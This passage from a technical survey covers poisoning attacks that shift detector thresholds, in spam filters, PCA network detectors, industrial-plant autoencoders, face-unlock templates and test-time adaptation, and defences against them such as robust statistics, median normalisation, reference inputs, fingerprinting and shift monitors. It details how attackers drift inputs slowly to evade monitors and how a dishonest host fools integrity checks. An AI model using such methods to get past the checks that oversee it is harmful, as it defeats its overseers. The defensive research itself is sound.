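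Besides shifting the scores, the dictionary messages evidently made spam and legitimate mail harder to tell apart, which no threshold can fix. The defence also makes the thresholds depend on mail from outsiders, which gives an attacker another way to influence them.

These were small experiments on a filter that scored words one at a time, so the percentages are weak evidence about current filters. The way an attacker gets messages into the training set doesn't depend on that design, though. Checking labels defends against false user reports, but it doesn't keep out spam that people have labelled correctly.

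### Poisoning a network detector over several weeks

Internet providers have used a more elaborate detector that applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the traffic on all of a network's links. PCA finds the few patterns of links varying together that account for most of the variation in traffic. The detector's score is the amount of traffic these patterns don't explain, so a sudden flood along one route normally stands out.

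An attacker planning such a flood can first send extra traffic of varying volume along the same route. At the next retraining, PCA treats the variation on that route as one of the main patterns, so the later flood leaves little unexplained. In early tests, adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links raised the miss rate from 4% to 24%. The attacker can also start with very little extra traffic and add more before each weekly retraining. When the volume grew by 5% a week, the flood had an even chance of going undetected after three weeks.

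Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied these attacks in *Antidote* and designed a detector to resist them. They found that moderate poisoning could bring the original PCA-based detector close to random guessing. Ordinary PCA finds directions with large variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. Their detector finds directions in which the typical deviation from the median is large, so a minority of extreme values has much less influence.

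They also replaced the threshold with one from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the usual bell curve, fitted to the median of the scores and their median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). In the malware scanner, the threshold of 2.33 is 3.45 median absolute deviations above the median of the harmless scores. If an attacker adds eleven files with very high scores to 1,000 harmless ones, a threshold computed as the median plus 3.45 deviations rises only to about 2.37, whereas the same eleven files would let the attacker choose a quantile threshold freely.

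A threshold set at a quantile gives roughly the intended false-positive rate whatever the shape of the score distribution, but the robust formula does so only if the fitted curve describes the highest scores well. An operator should therefore check the resulting rate on trusted data.

Poisoning had little effect on the new detector in the tests by Rubinstein and colleagues.

### Slow poisoning of industrial detectors

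Neural networks have since become common in research on detectors for industrial plants. A typical detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series of sensor readings and then reconstructs them. The score is the largest difference between a real reading and its reconstruction, and the detector raises an alarm if the score stays above the threshold for a set time. Pumps wear out and processes change, so the detector retrains on readings that caused no alarm.

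An attacker who controls one sensor may want to report a low water level so that the plant overfills a tank. To get the detector to accept that reading, the attacker first reports slightly false levels, waits for the detector to retrain on them, and then reports levels further from the true one. The poisoning works if the detector accepts the final false reading and raises no false alarms on normal data, since false alarms might alert the operators. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues explain that, without poisoning, it is difficult to do serious physical damage with altered readings alone while staying under the detector's threshold.

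#### Why the first detectors resisted

In the first study, *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) attacked an autoencoder trained on SWaT, a widely used dataset from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore. They tried to hide ten of the attacks recorded in the dataset but could hide only four, even after scaling the attacks down. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of those, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the fourth.

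They suggest two reasons. Physical laws connect the sensors, so a false water level conflicts with the flow into the tank. The network was also too small to learn the false pattern without making errors on normal readings. Many of the attacks were also extreme, including one with a false water level 81% above the highest in the training data.

A second study reversed much of this result. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, used the same plant but created the false readings by altering normal data, because the dataset doesn't contain the true levels during the recorded attacks. When the detector processed only two readings at a time, they hid all seven attacks they tried, using between one and eleven poisoned samples for each. Two of the seven had failed in 2020 against a model with the same four sensors, even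 when scaled down. The earlier resistance therefore seems to have come largely from how the attacks and retraining were simulated, and adding sensors is not a dependable defence.

Both studies assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Neither tested the attack on a running plant, and calculating the poisoned readings was too slow for real-time use.

#### What a lower threshold does

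In these detectors, the threshold determines both which readings raise an alarm and which readings the detector learns from. A lower threshold therefore forces the attacker to take smaller steps.

Kravchik and colleagues scaled the readings so that a sensor's normal range had a width of 1. At a threshold of 0.2, a slow attack meant to make a tank overflow needed only one or two poisoned samples. At 0.1, neither of their two methods could hide the attack within 300 attempts when the detector processed ten or more readings at a time. The threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing any false alarms on the dataset, so setting it at 0.2 made the attack easier without reducing false alarms.

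The centroid formula shows the same effect. Suppose the target lies three radii from the mean, so the attacker has to move the mean by two radii, which takes 2,000 requests with a memory of 1,000. If the operator halves the radius, the target is six of the new radii away, and the attacker has to move the mean by five of them, which takes 5,000 requests. The smaller radius also causes more false alarms.

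Using a separate, stricter cutoff for learning avoids that drawback. If the centroid detector keeps its original radius for alarms but learns only from requests within half that radius, each attack request moves the mean half as far, and the attacker needs 4,000 requests. The model will also adapt more slowly to real changes in traffic, and may never adapt to those outside the inner radius.

Kravchik and colleagues tested two other defences. Having the detector examine longer series of readings usually forced the attacker to use more poisoned samples, but it lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.846 for single readings to 0.828 for series of 30. Running a short-series and a long-series detector side by side, and raising an alarm if either flagged the readings, worked better. On artificial data, the attacker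 needed eight samples to poison the short-series detector alone, five to poison the long-series detector alone, and 62 to poison both together.

The last layer of the network also limited its output to twice the normal range. An attacker with unlimited time could move the detector anywhere within that limit but not beyond it.

#### Contaminated records

Many plants retrain occasionally from stored records instead of learning continuously. Attack data can enter their training sets through a missing label or a compromised archive. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data Contamination*, comparing eleven detectors on the SWaT data. They added attack records to the supposedly normal training data, equal to 1% to 10% of its size, and in a separate test added noise to normal records.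 They always set the threshold on uncontaminated data, so the results reflect only changes in the scoring function.

The table gives eight of the detectors. The last column is the lowest average F1 score in any of the tests.

| Detector | Attacks missed, clean training | F1, clean training | F1, worst contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Nearest neighbours | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
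| Angle-based | 20% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder with memory (LSTM) | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram | 34% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The first three detectors compare each reading with the 5 to 20 training records closest to it. If enough of those records come from an attack, a similar attack can look normal. Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack records cut these detectors' F1 scores by more than half. The last four rely on broader summaries of the data, so a few bad records affect them less, but they miss more attacks when the training data is clean.

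The data split probably exaggerates the contrast. For every detector in the table except the LSTM, the researchers split the records at random, so attack records in the training set may come from the same attack as a test record, sometimes only seconds apart. This is a fair test of an intruder who plants copies of the attack they will later launch, but planted records should harm a neighbour-based detector less when the later attack is new. Adding noise to normal records did little harm to any detector, though the tests used only one modest noise level.

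PCA's good result is consistent with the 2009 finding that poisoning can nearly disable it. Ozbek and colleagues chose attack records at random or by their closeness to the average, while the earlier attackers designed their traffic to change the patterns that PCA learns. Stability against contamination that isn't designed to mislead PCA is therefore weak evidence that it can resist a deliberate attack. The comparison also used a single plant, and the researchers tuned some detectors much more thoroughly than others.

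## Models that adapt to each user or each batch of inputs

The detectors in the previous section learn from everyone's traffic over days or weeks. Other systems adapt to a single user, or to the few hundred inputs they process together, so an attacker may need only a few crafted inputs to change a decision. As in input perturbation, the attacker crafts inputs, but the system makes the wrong decision on a different input, which can be unmodified and can belong to someone else.

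### Adding an impostor to a face template

A phone that unlocks by face recognition uses a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called its features. It stores the features of several photographs of the owner as a template. The score for a new face is the distance between its features and the template, and the phone accepts the face if that distance is small enough. Because people age and grow beards, many systems add newly accepted faces to the template. Apple's Face ID was doing this by 2019, both after a successful unlock and when the user typed the correct passcode right after a rejection.

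*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) presents an attack on this updating step. The attacker can stand in front of the camera and has one photograph of the owner, but can't read or edit the template. In the main tests, the attacker also knows the network, the type of classifier and its threshold.

The attacker wears glasses with a coloured pattern, computed to move the attacker's features part of the way towards the owner's. If this brings the face just inside the accepted region, the system adds it to the template, and the region grows or moves towards the attacker's real face. The attacker repeats this with new glasses until the system accepts the attacker without glasses. To judge how strong each pattern had to be, the researchers first practised on ten other pairs of attackers and victims. The system then accepted at least 79% of the faces they chose this way.

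The experiments covered 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims on three networks, and each template started with ten photographs. An attack counted as a success once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's undisguised photographs. The ranges in the table cover the three networks.

| What the system measures distance to | Success after 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
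| The average of the stored faces | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| A boundary fitted around them (support vector machine) | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| The nearest stored face | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

Geometry probably explains the gap between the first and last rows. A system that uses the average works like the centroid detector with unlimited memory, so by the formula in the previous section, ten new faces can move the average of ten stored ones by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ times the threshold distance. If the system uses the nearest stored face, each stored face has its own accepted region, and a single new face on the edge can extend the overall accepted region by the full threshold distance in the attacker's direction.

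The owner has little reason to notice, because the system keeps the old faces and still accepts the owner about as often as before. In an earlier attack by Biggio and colleagues, the system started with five faces and discarded old ones. It rejected the owner more than 40% of the time after five injections and more than 90% after ten. A locked-out owner will probably enrol again, which removes the attacker's faces.

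Attackers who had to compute the patterns on a substitute network succeeded in only about 15% of cases after ten attempts, and even they had practised on the real system to learn which patterns it would accept. Lovisotto and colleagues added the glasses to photographs digitally, so the success rates may not apply to printed glasses or current phones.

### Detecting a poisoned template

The stopping rule that Kloft and Laskov proposed for network detectors, which halts learning when false positives rise, would miss this attack because the system rarely rejects the owner. Lovisotto and colleagues look at the direction of each update instead. If $c$ is the average of the template and $x_i$ is a newly added face, the direction is $\Delta_i = c - x_i$. The detector compares successive directions by their cosine similarity,

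$$\cos\theta = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_{i+1}}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_{i+1}\|},$$

which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Crafted faces all lie towards the attacker, so their similarity is high.

Genuine changes in appearance can also go in a consistent direction, since every photograph with a new beard differs from the old ones in much the same way. The researchers therefore compared the attacks with 1.13 million legitimate updates. When the cutoff was set so that the detector missed attacks and flagged legitimate updates at the same rate, that rate was 5–8%, depending on the network. Owners who put on glasses or sunglasses were harder to tell from attackers, and the rate for them was 11–15%. On a system that uses the average face, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second injection. At that point, the system still accepted the undisguised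 attacker less than 6% of the time.

The detector needs two updates to compare, so it can't catch an attack that succeeds with the first injection. On a system that uses the nearest stored face, this happened in 38–61% of cases. The tests used unbroken runs of crafted faces. An attacker would break up the suspicious pairs by waiting for the owner to unlock the phone between injections, so comparing each update with several earlier ones would be safer. Windows Hello avoided the problem by asking for a PIN or password before every update, which is less convenient but keeps out anyone who doesn't know it.

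### How the rest of a batch changes a decision

A network trained on clear photographs makes many more errors on noisy or foggy ones. Test-time adaptation reduces these errors by adjusting the network to the unlabelled inputs it is currently processing. The simplest form changes only batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales each internal value $z$:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

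Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of that value, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. An ordinary network keeps the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ computed during training, while an adapting network recomputes them for each batch. Some methods also adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the network's predictions more confident.

Suppose a batch contains 190 harmless images whose values for one feature follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ten malicious images with a value of 20. The malicious images raise $\mu$ from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ from 1 to about 4.5. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, a harmless image's value of 0.5 now becomes $-0.11$ instead of staying at 0.5. Many networks replace negative values with zero at the next step, so they lose the feature for that image even though the attacker did not modify the image.

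Raising $\mu$ has the same effect as lowering $\beta$, which is a bias. The attacker can therefore shift biases throughout the network without write access to the model. If the network recomputes only $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the shift ends with the batch, but changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can carry over to later batches. Either way, the attack requires the service to process the attacker's inputs together with other people's.

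Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, used this to attack a chosen image. Their attacker, who might be a malicious insider, knows the network's current parameters and can read but not alter other people's images in the batch. The attacker picks one of those images and a wrong label for it, then submits malicious images to the same batch, adjusting their pixels by gradient descent until the network gives the chosen image that label.

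The table shows how often this worked with six adaptation methods and batches of 200 images. The test images come from standard collections, with noise, blur or weather effects added. The largest set, ImageNet-C, has 1,000 categories.

| Test images | 10 malicious (5%) | 20 malicious (10%) | 40 malicious (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 26–47% | 72–94% | practically 100% |
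| ImageNet-C | 93–99% | 100% | not reported |

The share of malicious images an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the task and the network. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, a version of the attack that tried to preserve the other decisions in the batch still succeeded more than 75% of the time, and accuracy on the other images fell by only about two percentage points. Malicious images that looked almost normal also worked, but the attacker needed 32 of them for near-certain success on ImageNet-C.

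### Replacing the average with the median

In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replace $\mu$ with the batch median. They prove that one malicious input can move an average by any amount, but that malicious inputs can't push the median outside the range of the harmless values if they make up less than half of the batch. In the example above, the median moves only from 0 to about 0.07, and the harmless image keeps a positive value of about 0.09.

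That value is still far below 0.5 because the method computes the spread from squared deviations, which the ten extreme values inflate. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based spread. It gave strong protection but made the network much less accurate, so they left it out.

Their attacker knew about the defence and had the same kind of access as in the 2023 attack. The table gives the results when the network recomputed only its normalisation statistics.

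| Test images | Malicious images in 200 | Attack success, average | Attack success, median | Errors without attack, average | Errors without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

The median reduces accuracy only slightly on the two smaller collections and by three points on ImageNet-C. It gives less protection as the attacker's share of the images grows. When 80 of 200 images were malicious, the attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 38% of the time with the median, compared with 99% with the average.

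### Attackers who know less

Another version of the 2023 attack aims to cause as many errors as possible, but it requires the correct labels of other people's images, which even an insider would not normally have. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues found in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) that this version lost most of its effect when it used the network's own predictions instead.

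The researchers then built a version of the attack that needs no labels. It pushes the features of other people's images away from the average for their predicted class and towards the average of the whole batch, which blurs the differences between classes. It caused about as many errors as the version with labels, and they conclude that existing defences, including the median, are either ineffective against it or unsuited to the setting. Needing labels is not an obstacle for attacks on a chosen image, because the attacker already knows which wrong label to aim for.

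*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes the bigger assumption that the attacker can read other people's images. Its attacker knows only the original network, before any adaptation, and sees only the network's outputs for the attacker's own inputs. The attacker uses those outputs to train a substitute that follows the real network as it adapts.

Under these conditions, the 2023 attack raised the average error rate on CIFAR-10-C across seven adaptation methods only from 18.3% to 20.1%, when the researchers used half of the attacker's own images in place of the unseen ones. The researchers' own attack raised it to about 36%. This attack keeps the internal features of the crafted images statistically close to those of ordinary images, so that the damage is more likely to carry over to images the attacker has never seen.

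Individual methods differed widely from the average. Error rates rose from about 20% to more than 70% on the two simplest methods, but by only about one percentage point on the two most resistant. A network that doesn't adapt is immune to this kind of attack, but it got 43.8% of the images wrong. Even under attack, the adaptive methods therefore made fewer errors on average than a network that doesn't adapt, though the simplest methods made more.

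Su and colleagues then added protections to one of the simple methods. Excluding images on which the network was very uncertain from learning cut the error rate under attack from 74% to 36%. Requiring consistent answers on altered copies of each image brought it down to 20%, about the same as without an attack. A second attack used crafted images on which the network was confidently wrong, so the uncertainty filter helped much less, cutting errors only from 54% to 46%. The consistency requirement cut them further to 24%.

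#### Marking the target instead of seeing it

*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) describes an attack that affects only images carrying a trigger, such as a small patch that the attacker has stuck on an object. The attacker sends crafted images that make the network give any picture with the trigger a chosen label. The attacker doesn't need to see the targeted picture, which someone else may take and submit.

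The attacker prepares by running simulated batches of their own images through the original network. Some images carry the trigger, some carry the adjustable changes, and the rest are clean. The attacker searches for changes that cause the triggered images to receive the chosen label, giving less weight to keeping the predictions on clean images the same.

Across five adaptation methods and two kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded 79–96% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and 88–97% on ImageNet-C. Without the crafted images, the trigger produced the chosen label less than 4% of the time. The attack therefore still relies partly on perturbing the target input, though the person who submits that input may not know it has been perturbed. Neither this study nor the one by Su and colleagues shows an attacker forcing a chosen label onto a particular unmodified image without seeing it.

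These success rates also depend on the attacker supplying half of each batch. Average success fell to about 60% when the attacker's share varied at random between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when it was mostly close to 10%. A busy public service would therefore be a much harder target than one with few users.

The median did little to stop this attack, which still succeeded 72–84% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that the median mainly makes the attacker's search harder. Slightly changing any other value doesn't change the median, so gradient descent gets no guidance. They ran their search against a network that used ordinary averages, and the resulting images also worked against the median. If they are right, the low success rates that Park and colleagues measured may partly reflect a poor search. But an attacker who supplies half the batch already exceeds the share that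 the median is guaranteed to withstand, so this result doesn't show how well the median protects against an attacker who supplies less.

Averaging the network's parameters over many updates worked better, cutting the attack's success rate to about 13%. The attacker could raise it to about 41% by also blurring, cropping and flipping the crafted images, without otherwise tailoring the attack to the defence.

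## Detecting that a threshold has moved

A defender who knows what the threshold should be can detect most tampering by comparing that value with the threshold in use. Detection is harder when the system's normal procedure produces a bad threshold from poisoned data. The table lists the checks in order of effort, from least to most.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the running threshold and parameters with approved copies | Edited settings, altered bias or weights | A threshold correctly computed from poisoned data |
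| Recompute decisions from logged scores | A program that uses a different threshold from the approved one | Changes to the bias or weights, which alter the scores themselves |
| Submit reference inputs | Any change that moves one of them across the boundary | Changes limited to certain people, inputs or batches |
| Watch flag rates and score distributions | Large, lasting shifts from any cause | Small or brief shifts |

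The AUC is not in the table because it is the same at every threshold. Kloft and Laskov's proposed safeguard stops learning when false positives rise, so it also misses a raised threshold, which makes them fall. The audit in Confidential Guardian examines a model's confidence but not the threshold.

### Approved copies and logged scores

The usual tool for the first check is a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one byte of a file. The defender should hash the settings, the model and the program. The running program should also report the threshold it is using, because a memory fault can change the threshold without changing the files.

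A hash doesn't help if the monthly calibration job has processed an attacker's files, because the stored threshold is still the one the job calculated. Checking the size of the change helps only a little. When each calibration uses 1,000 clean files, the example scanner's threshold typically changes by about 0.17 by chance. A jump from 2.33 to 4.0 would stand out, but the 0.25 rise caused by five high-scoring files would not.

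Comparing the new files' scores with the old threshold works better. If 200 clean files joined the set this month, about two should score above it. Five crafted files would raise the count to about seven, which rarely happens by chance.

The second check requires a log of every score and decision. If someone raises the scanner's threshold to 2.8, about 134 logged decisions a day contradict the approved threshold, and one is enough to prove a change. The defender can also use a day's log to locate the real threshold, to within about 0.006 in the example. If the attacker instead lowers the bias by 0.47, every logged decision matches the approved threshold. The defender then has to rescore some stored inputs with an approved copy of the model to detect the change.

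Both checks assume that the defender can inspect the system's internals. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) points out that a dishonest cloud provider can return the original model's hash while serving a different model. *Michscan* (2025) is designed for customers who license a model without access to its parameters, and checks the model's integrity by measuring the power used while it runs.

### How many reference inputs a test needs

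Reference inputs need only the ability to submit inputs and see decisions. Suppose a defender submits a fresh random sample of inputs with known labels and wants to know whether an error rate has changed from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The one-sided formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the number of inputs as

$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma_0 + 0.842\,\sigma_1}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2, \qquad \text{where } \sigma_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i).$$

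The factors 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and give the test a 5% chance of a false alarm (its significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (its power).

| Change to detect | Inputs needed | With NIST's continuity correction |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.5% | 1,990 known-harmless | 2,190 |
| Detection rate falls from 90% to 80% | 69 known-harmful | 79 |

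The first test needs so many inputs because false positives are rare. Two thousand harmless inputs produce about 20 false positives before the change and about 10 after it.

The two rows describe changes of different sizes, but even for the same change, detection takes fewer harmful inputs than harmless ones. Raising the example scanner's threshold from 2.33 to 2.58 halves the false-positive rate and lowers the detection rate from 95.3% to 92.3%. By the same formula, detecting this change takes about 370 harmful inputs or 1,990 harmless ones.

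A defender can detect a moved threshold much more easily by resubmitting the same inputs every time. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, there is no sampling noise, and one changed decision proves that something has changed. The sample then only has to include an input whose score lies between the old and new thresholds. For the first row of the table, about 320 random harmless inputs give an 80% chance of including one, and for the second row, 16 random harmful inputs give the same chance.

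### Inputs just either side of the threshold

Most of those 320 inputs don't help detect a change, because their scores are far from the threshold. A harmless file that scores 0 would reveal a change only if someone lowered the threshold below 0. Two files that score 2.30 and 2.36 reveal any move of more than 0.03 from 2.33, in either direction. Adding files that score 2.6, 3.0 and 4.0 shows roughly how far the threshold has risen.

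The test inputs shouldn't be so close to the threshold that rounding errors or a change of hardware can flip their classification. They also have to stay out of the calibration set and the training data, or the test will gradually alter the system. Inputs near the threshold should vary in content, because an attacker who changes the weights to pass one message mostly affects messages that resemble it.

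A changed threshold applies to the reference inputs as well as to all others. An attacker who rewrites the weights instead can keep the labels of the reference inputs the same, if they know which inputs these are. Zhao and colleagues, for example, changed the label of one image while keeping the labels of up to 999 others fixed. The defender should therefore keep the reference inputs secret and replace some of them regularly.

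The same principle works for language models. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are practically tied. Services usually offer a temperature setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At the lowest temperature, if one word is clearly the most likely, the model gives it every time, even after a small change to its parameters. If two words are tied, the model gives sometimes one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change is enough to make it give the same one every time. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the detectability of a small change goes to infinity at a tie and to zero without one.

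Researchers submitted short random inputs three times each and kept those that produced different answers. They found such inputs for 78% of 131 commercial services. In a separate test set up earlier, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. For one of these, the provider's public log confirmed that the service had replaced its model. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per service per year.

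### Inputs chosen for their sensitivity to parameters

Inputs near one threshold may not react to a change elsewhere in a network. He and colleagues introduced sensitive-sample fingerprinting to catch changes to a model that a customer has uploaded to the cloud. The customer starts with an ordinary image and alters it slightly to maximise

$$S(x) = \left\|\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|_F^2,$$

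the sum of the squared rates at which the outputs $f$ change with each parameter in $W$. A weight has no effect on an input if the neuron that feeds it is inactive, so the customer picks a set of samples that together activate as many neurons as possible. The customer records the original model's answers and later compares them with the answers from the cloud.

If a classifier converts its score into a probability $p$ with the logistic function, $p$ changes with the output bias at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$, the usual decision boundary. But if the cutoff is 0.91 and the service returns only labels, the useful inputs for detecting a change are those with $p$ near 0.91. The gradient can't be used to find these inputs, because a cutoff stored outside the model is not one of the model's parameters.

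From the predicted label alone, one sensitive sample detected a backdoor in a face-recognition network 94.1% of the time, and three detected it every time. For a network compressed to lower precision, the detection rate was 50% with one sample and 95% with three. Two ordinary images detected a poisoned traffic-sign network only 10.6% of the time, while two sensitive samples almost always did. There were no false alarms because an unchanged network gave the same answer each time it received the same input. The method can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate update, so the customer needs new samples after every release.

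Later methods search for the decision boundary directly. In *SDBF*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) place samples near steep parts of the boundary, where outputs change quickly. The method needs only the output label, and they report that it is more sensitive than earlier label-only methods and requires less computation.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) tested five such methods on 270 image classifiers whose alterations included backdoors, flipped bits and compression. The label changed in 7.1% of cases for ordinary images, 13% for samples from the 2018 method and 49% for samples from the 2025 method. The 2018 method's advantage over ordinary images was much smaller than in the original experiments.

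They also found that a dishonest host can recognise the sensitive samples and answer them with a saved copy of the original model. Sensitive samples then needed more queries than ordinary images, 221 of which were enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed labels. A customer who distrusts the host should therefore include ordinary inputs in the test. This precaution matters less to a company that runs its own classifier and worries about an intruder editing a settings file.

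### Watching flag rates and scores

The last check, counting the files flagged each day, needs no labels or special inputs. The example scanner flags about 1,042 files a day. If each file has an independent 10% chance of being harmful, that count varies by about 30 either way, so a fall of 134 after the threshold is raised to 2.8 would stand out. But real malware comes in waves. If the number of harmful files rises or falls by 20% from one day to the next, the count changes by about 190, which is enough to hide the attack.

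A monitor can also compare the distribution of recent scores with that of a reference set. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, did this for classifiers that screen text for language models. The monitor measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \sup_x |F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)|,$$

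and raises an alarm when $D$ is too large. It detected 86.8% of shifts, after an average of about 40 inputs when it compared 100 at a time. This was a fairly easy test, because the traffic changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. With more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative data.

Lowering the example scanner's bias by 0.47 would produce a $D$ of about 0.17, which is large enough to detect with a few hundred files. Raising the threshold by the same amount leaves $D$ at zero because no score changes. A monitor that tracks the score minus the running threshold would detect both.

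The reference set must stay fixed. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain that if new scores keep being added, those from after a shift soon make the shift look normal. They also address repeated testing. A test with 5% significance, run daily, raises about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on whether each new score will rank high or low in the reference set. Without a shift, the bets can't increase the stake on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Raising an alarm at 20 therefore keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the reference set is representative. When the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, the monitor detected it two to five times faster than earlier monitors of this kind.

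### Telling an attack from ordinary change

A change in the flag rate has many possible causes. The scanner's daily count of flagged files would fall to about 500 if someone raised the threshold to 4.0, or if the number of harmful files fell from 1,000 to about 425. The score log distinguishes these cases, because about 1,042 files would still score above 2.33 in the first and only about 500 in the second. The table shows how reference inputs separate other causes.

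| Cause | Scores of live inputs | Scores of reference inputs | Decisions on reference inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited threshold or poisoned calibration | Same | Same | Change near the threshold |
| Lowered bias | All fall equally | All fall equally | Change near the threshold |
| Poisoned retraining | Change | Change for some inputs | May change |
| New traffic or a different base rate | Change | Same | Same |
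| Model update that rescales scores | Change | Change, mostly in the same order | Mostly the same after proper recalibration |

A change in reference decisions is suspicious when it does not coincide with a release, retraining or recalibration, but it can still be a fault. In November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, which routes and protects web traffic, corrupted a file used to judge whether visitors are bots (Cloudflare, 2025). On the company's older system, every visitor received a score of zero, which marks a bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away many real visitors, even though no customer's threshold had changed. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to fail at the same time.

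An alarm that the data has changed is by itself weak evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports experiments that poisoned detectors for networks of connected devices, in which only a small share of the alarms coincided with poisoning. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks that try to fool a malware classifier and its drift detector together.

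*WATCH* (2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm only for harmful ones. This should reduce false alarms, but the monitor may also adapt to an attacker who changes the inputs slowly, so the defender still needs a fixed set of reference inputs.

### Keeping false-positive rates stable across updates

Model updates make a moved threshold harder to detect because they can change the meaning of every score. A threshold of 0.9 may give a false-positive rate of 0.1% in one release and 1% in the next. If the threshold changes with every release, an attacker's edit is easy to miss. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, July 2026) describes a solution from Cisco.

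For each release, the operator scores a large set of harmless inputs and uses the results to build a curve that converts raw scores into calibrated ones. A calibrated threshold of 0.3 always gives a false-positive rate of 1%, a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.1%, and a threshold of 0.7 gives 0.01%. The operator can then leave the threshold at 0.5 through every update, so any other value needs an explanation.

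Berlin tested the method on credit-card transactions, using 59,706 legitimate ones to build the curve and 139,315 others to check it. The measured rates were 1.023% for a target of 1% and 0.1005% for a target of 0.1%. To estimate a false-positive rate $p$ to within a relative error $r$ about 95% of the time, the operator needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2p}$$

harmless inputs. For an error of up to a quarter, that is 6,400 inputs at a target of 1% and 64,000 at 0.1%.

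The method uses no harmful inputs, so it can't show that a new release misses more attacks. Its stated rates also become inaccurate if harmless traffic changes. An attacker can leave the threshold at 0.5 and alter the curve instead, so the defender has to include the curve in the hash check. The attacker can also poison the harmless inputs. With 64,000 inputs and a target of 0.1%, about 65 very high-scoring files would be enough to control the 0.1% point on the curve.

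### Slow and intermittent shifts

Attackers can also move a threshold slowly to avoid an alarm. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied gradual change in four simulated walking robots. A neural network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and three kinds of detector checked for unusual prediction errors. Hong added a steadily growing error to the readings. When this error was made to grow faster, the detection rate jumped from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range of speeds. With one type of detector, the speed at which the jump occurred varied about tenfold with the settings.

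These were robot controllers, not classifiers, and each run ended 700 steps after the drift began, so some of the slowest drifts might have become detectable later. Still, the sharp jump means that a monitor that catches every fast attack in testing may miss every slow one, so a defender should test it against drifts of several speeds, including very slow ones. In one of the four simulations, the robot usually fell before any detector reacted, so the time to detection matters as well as the detection rate.

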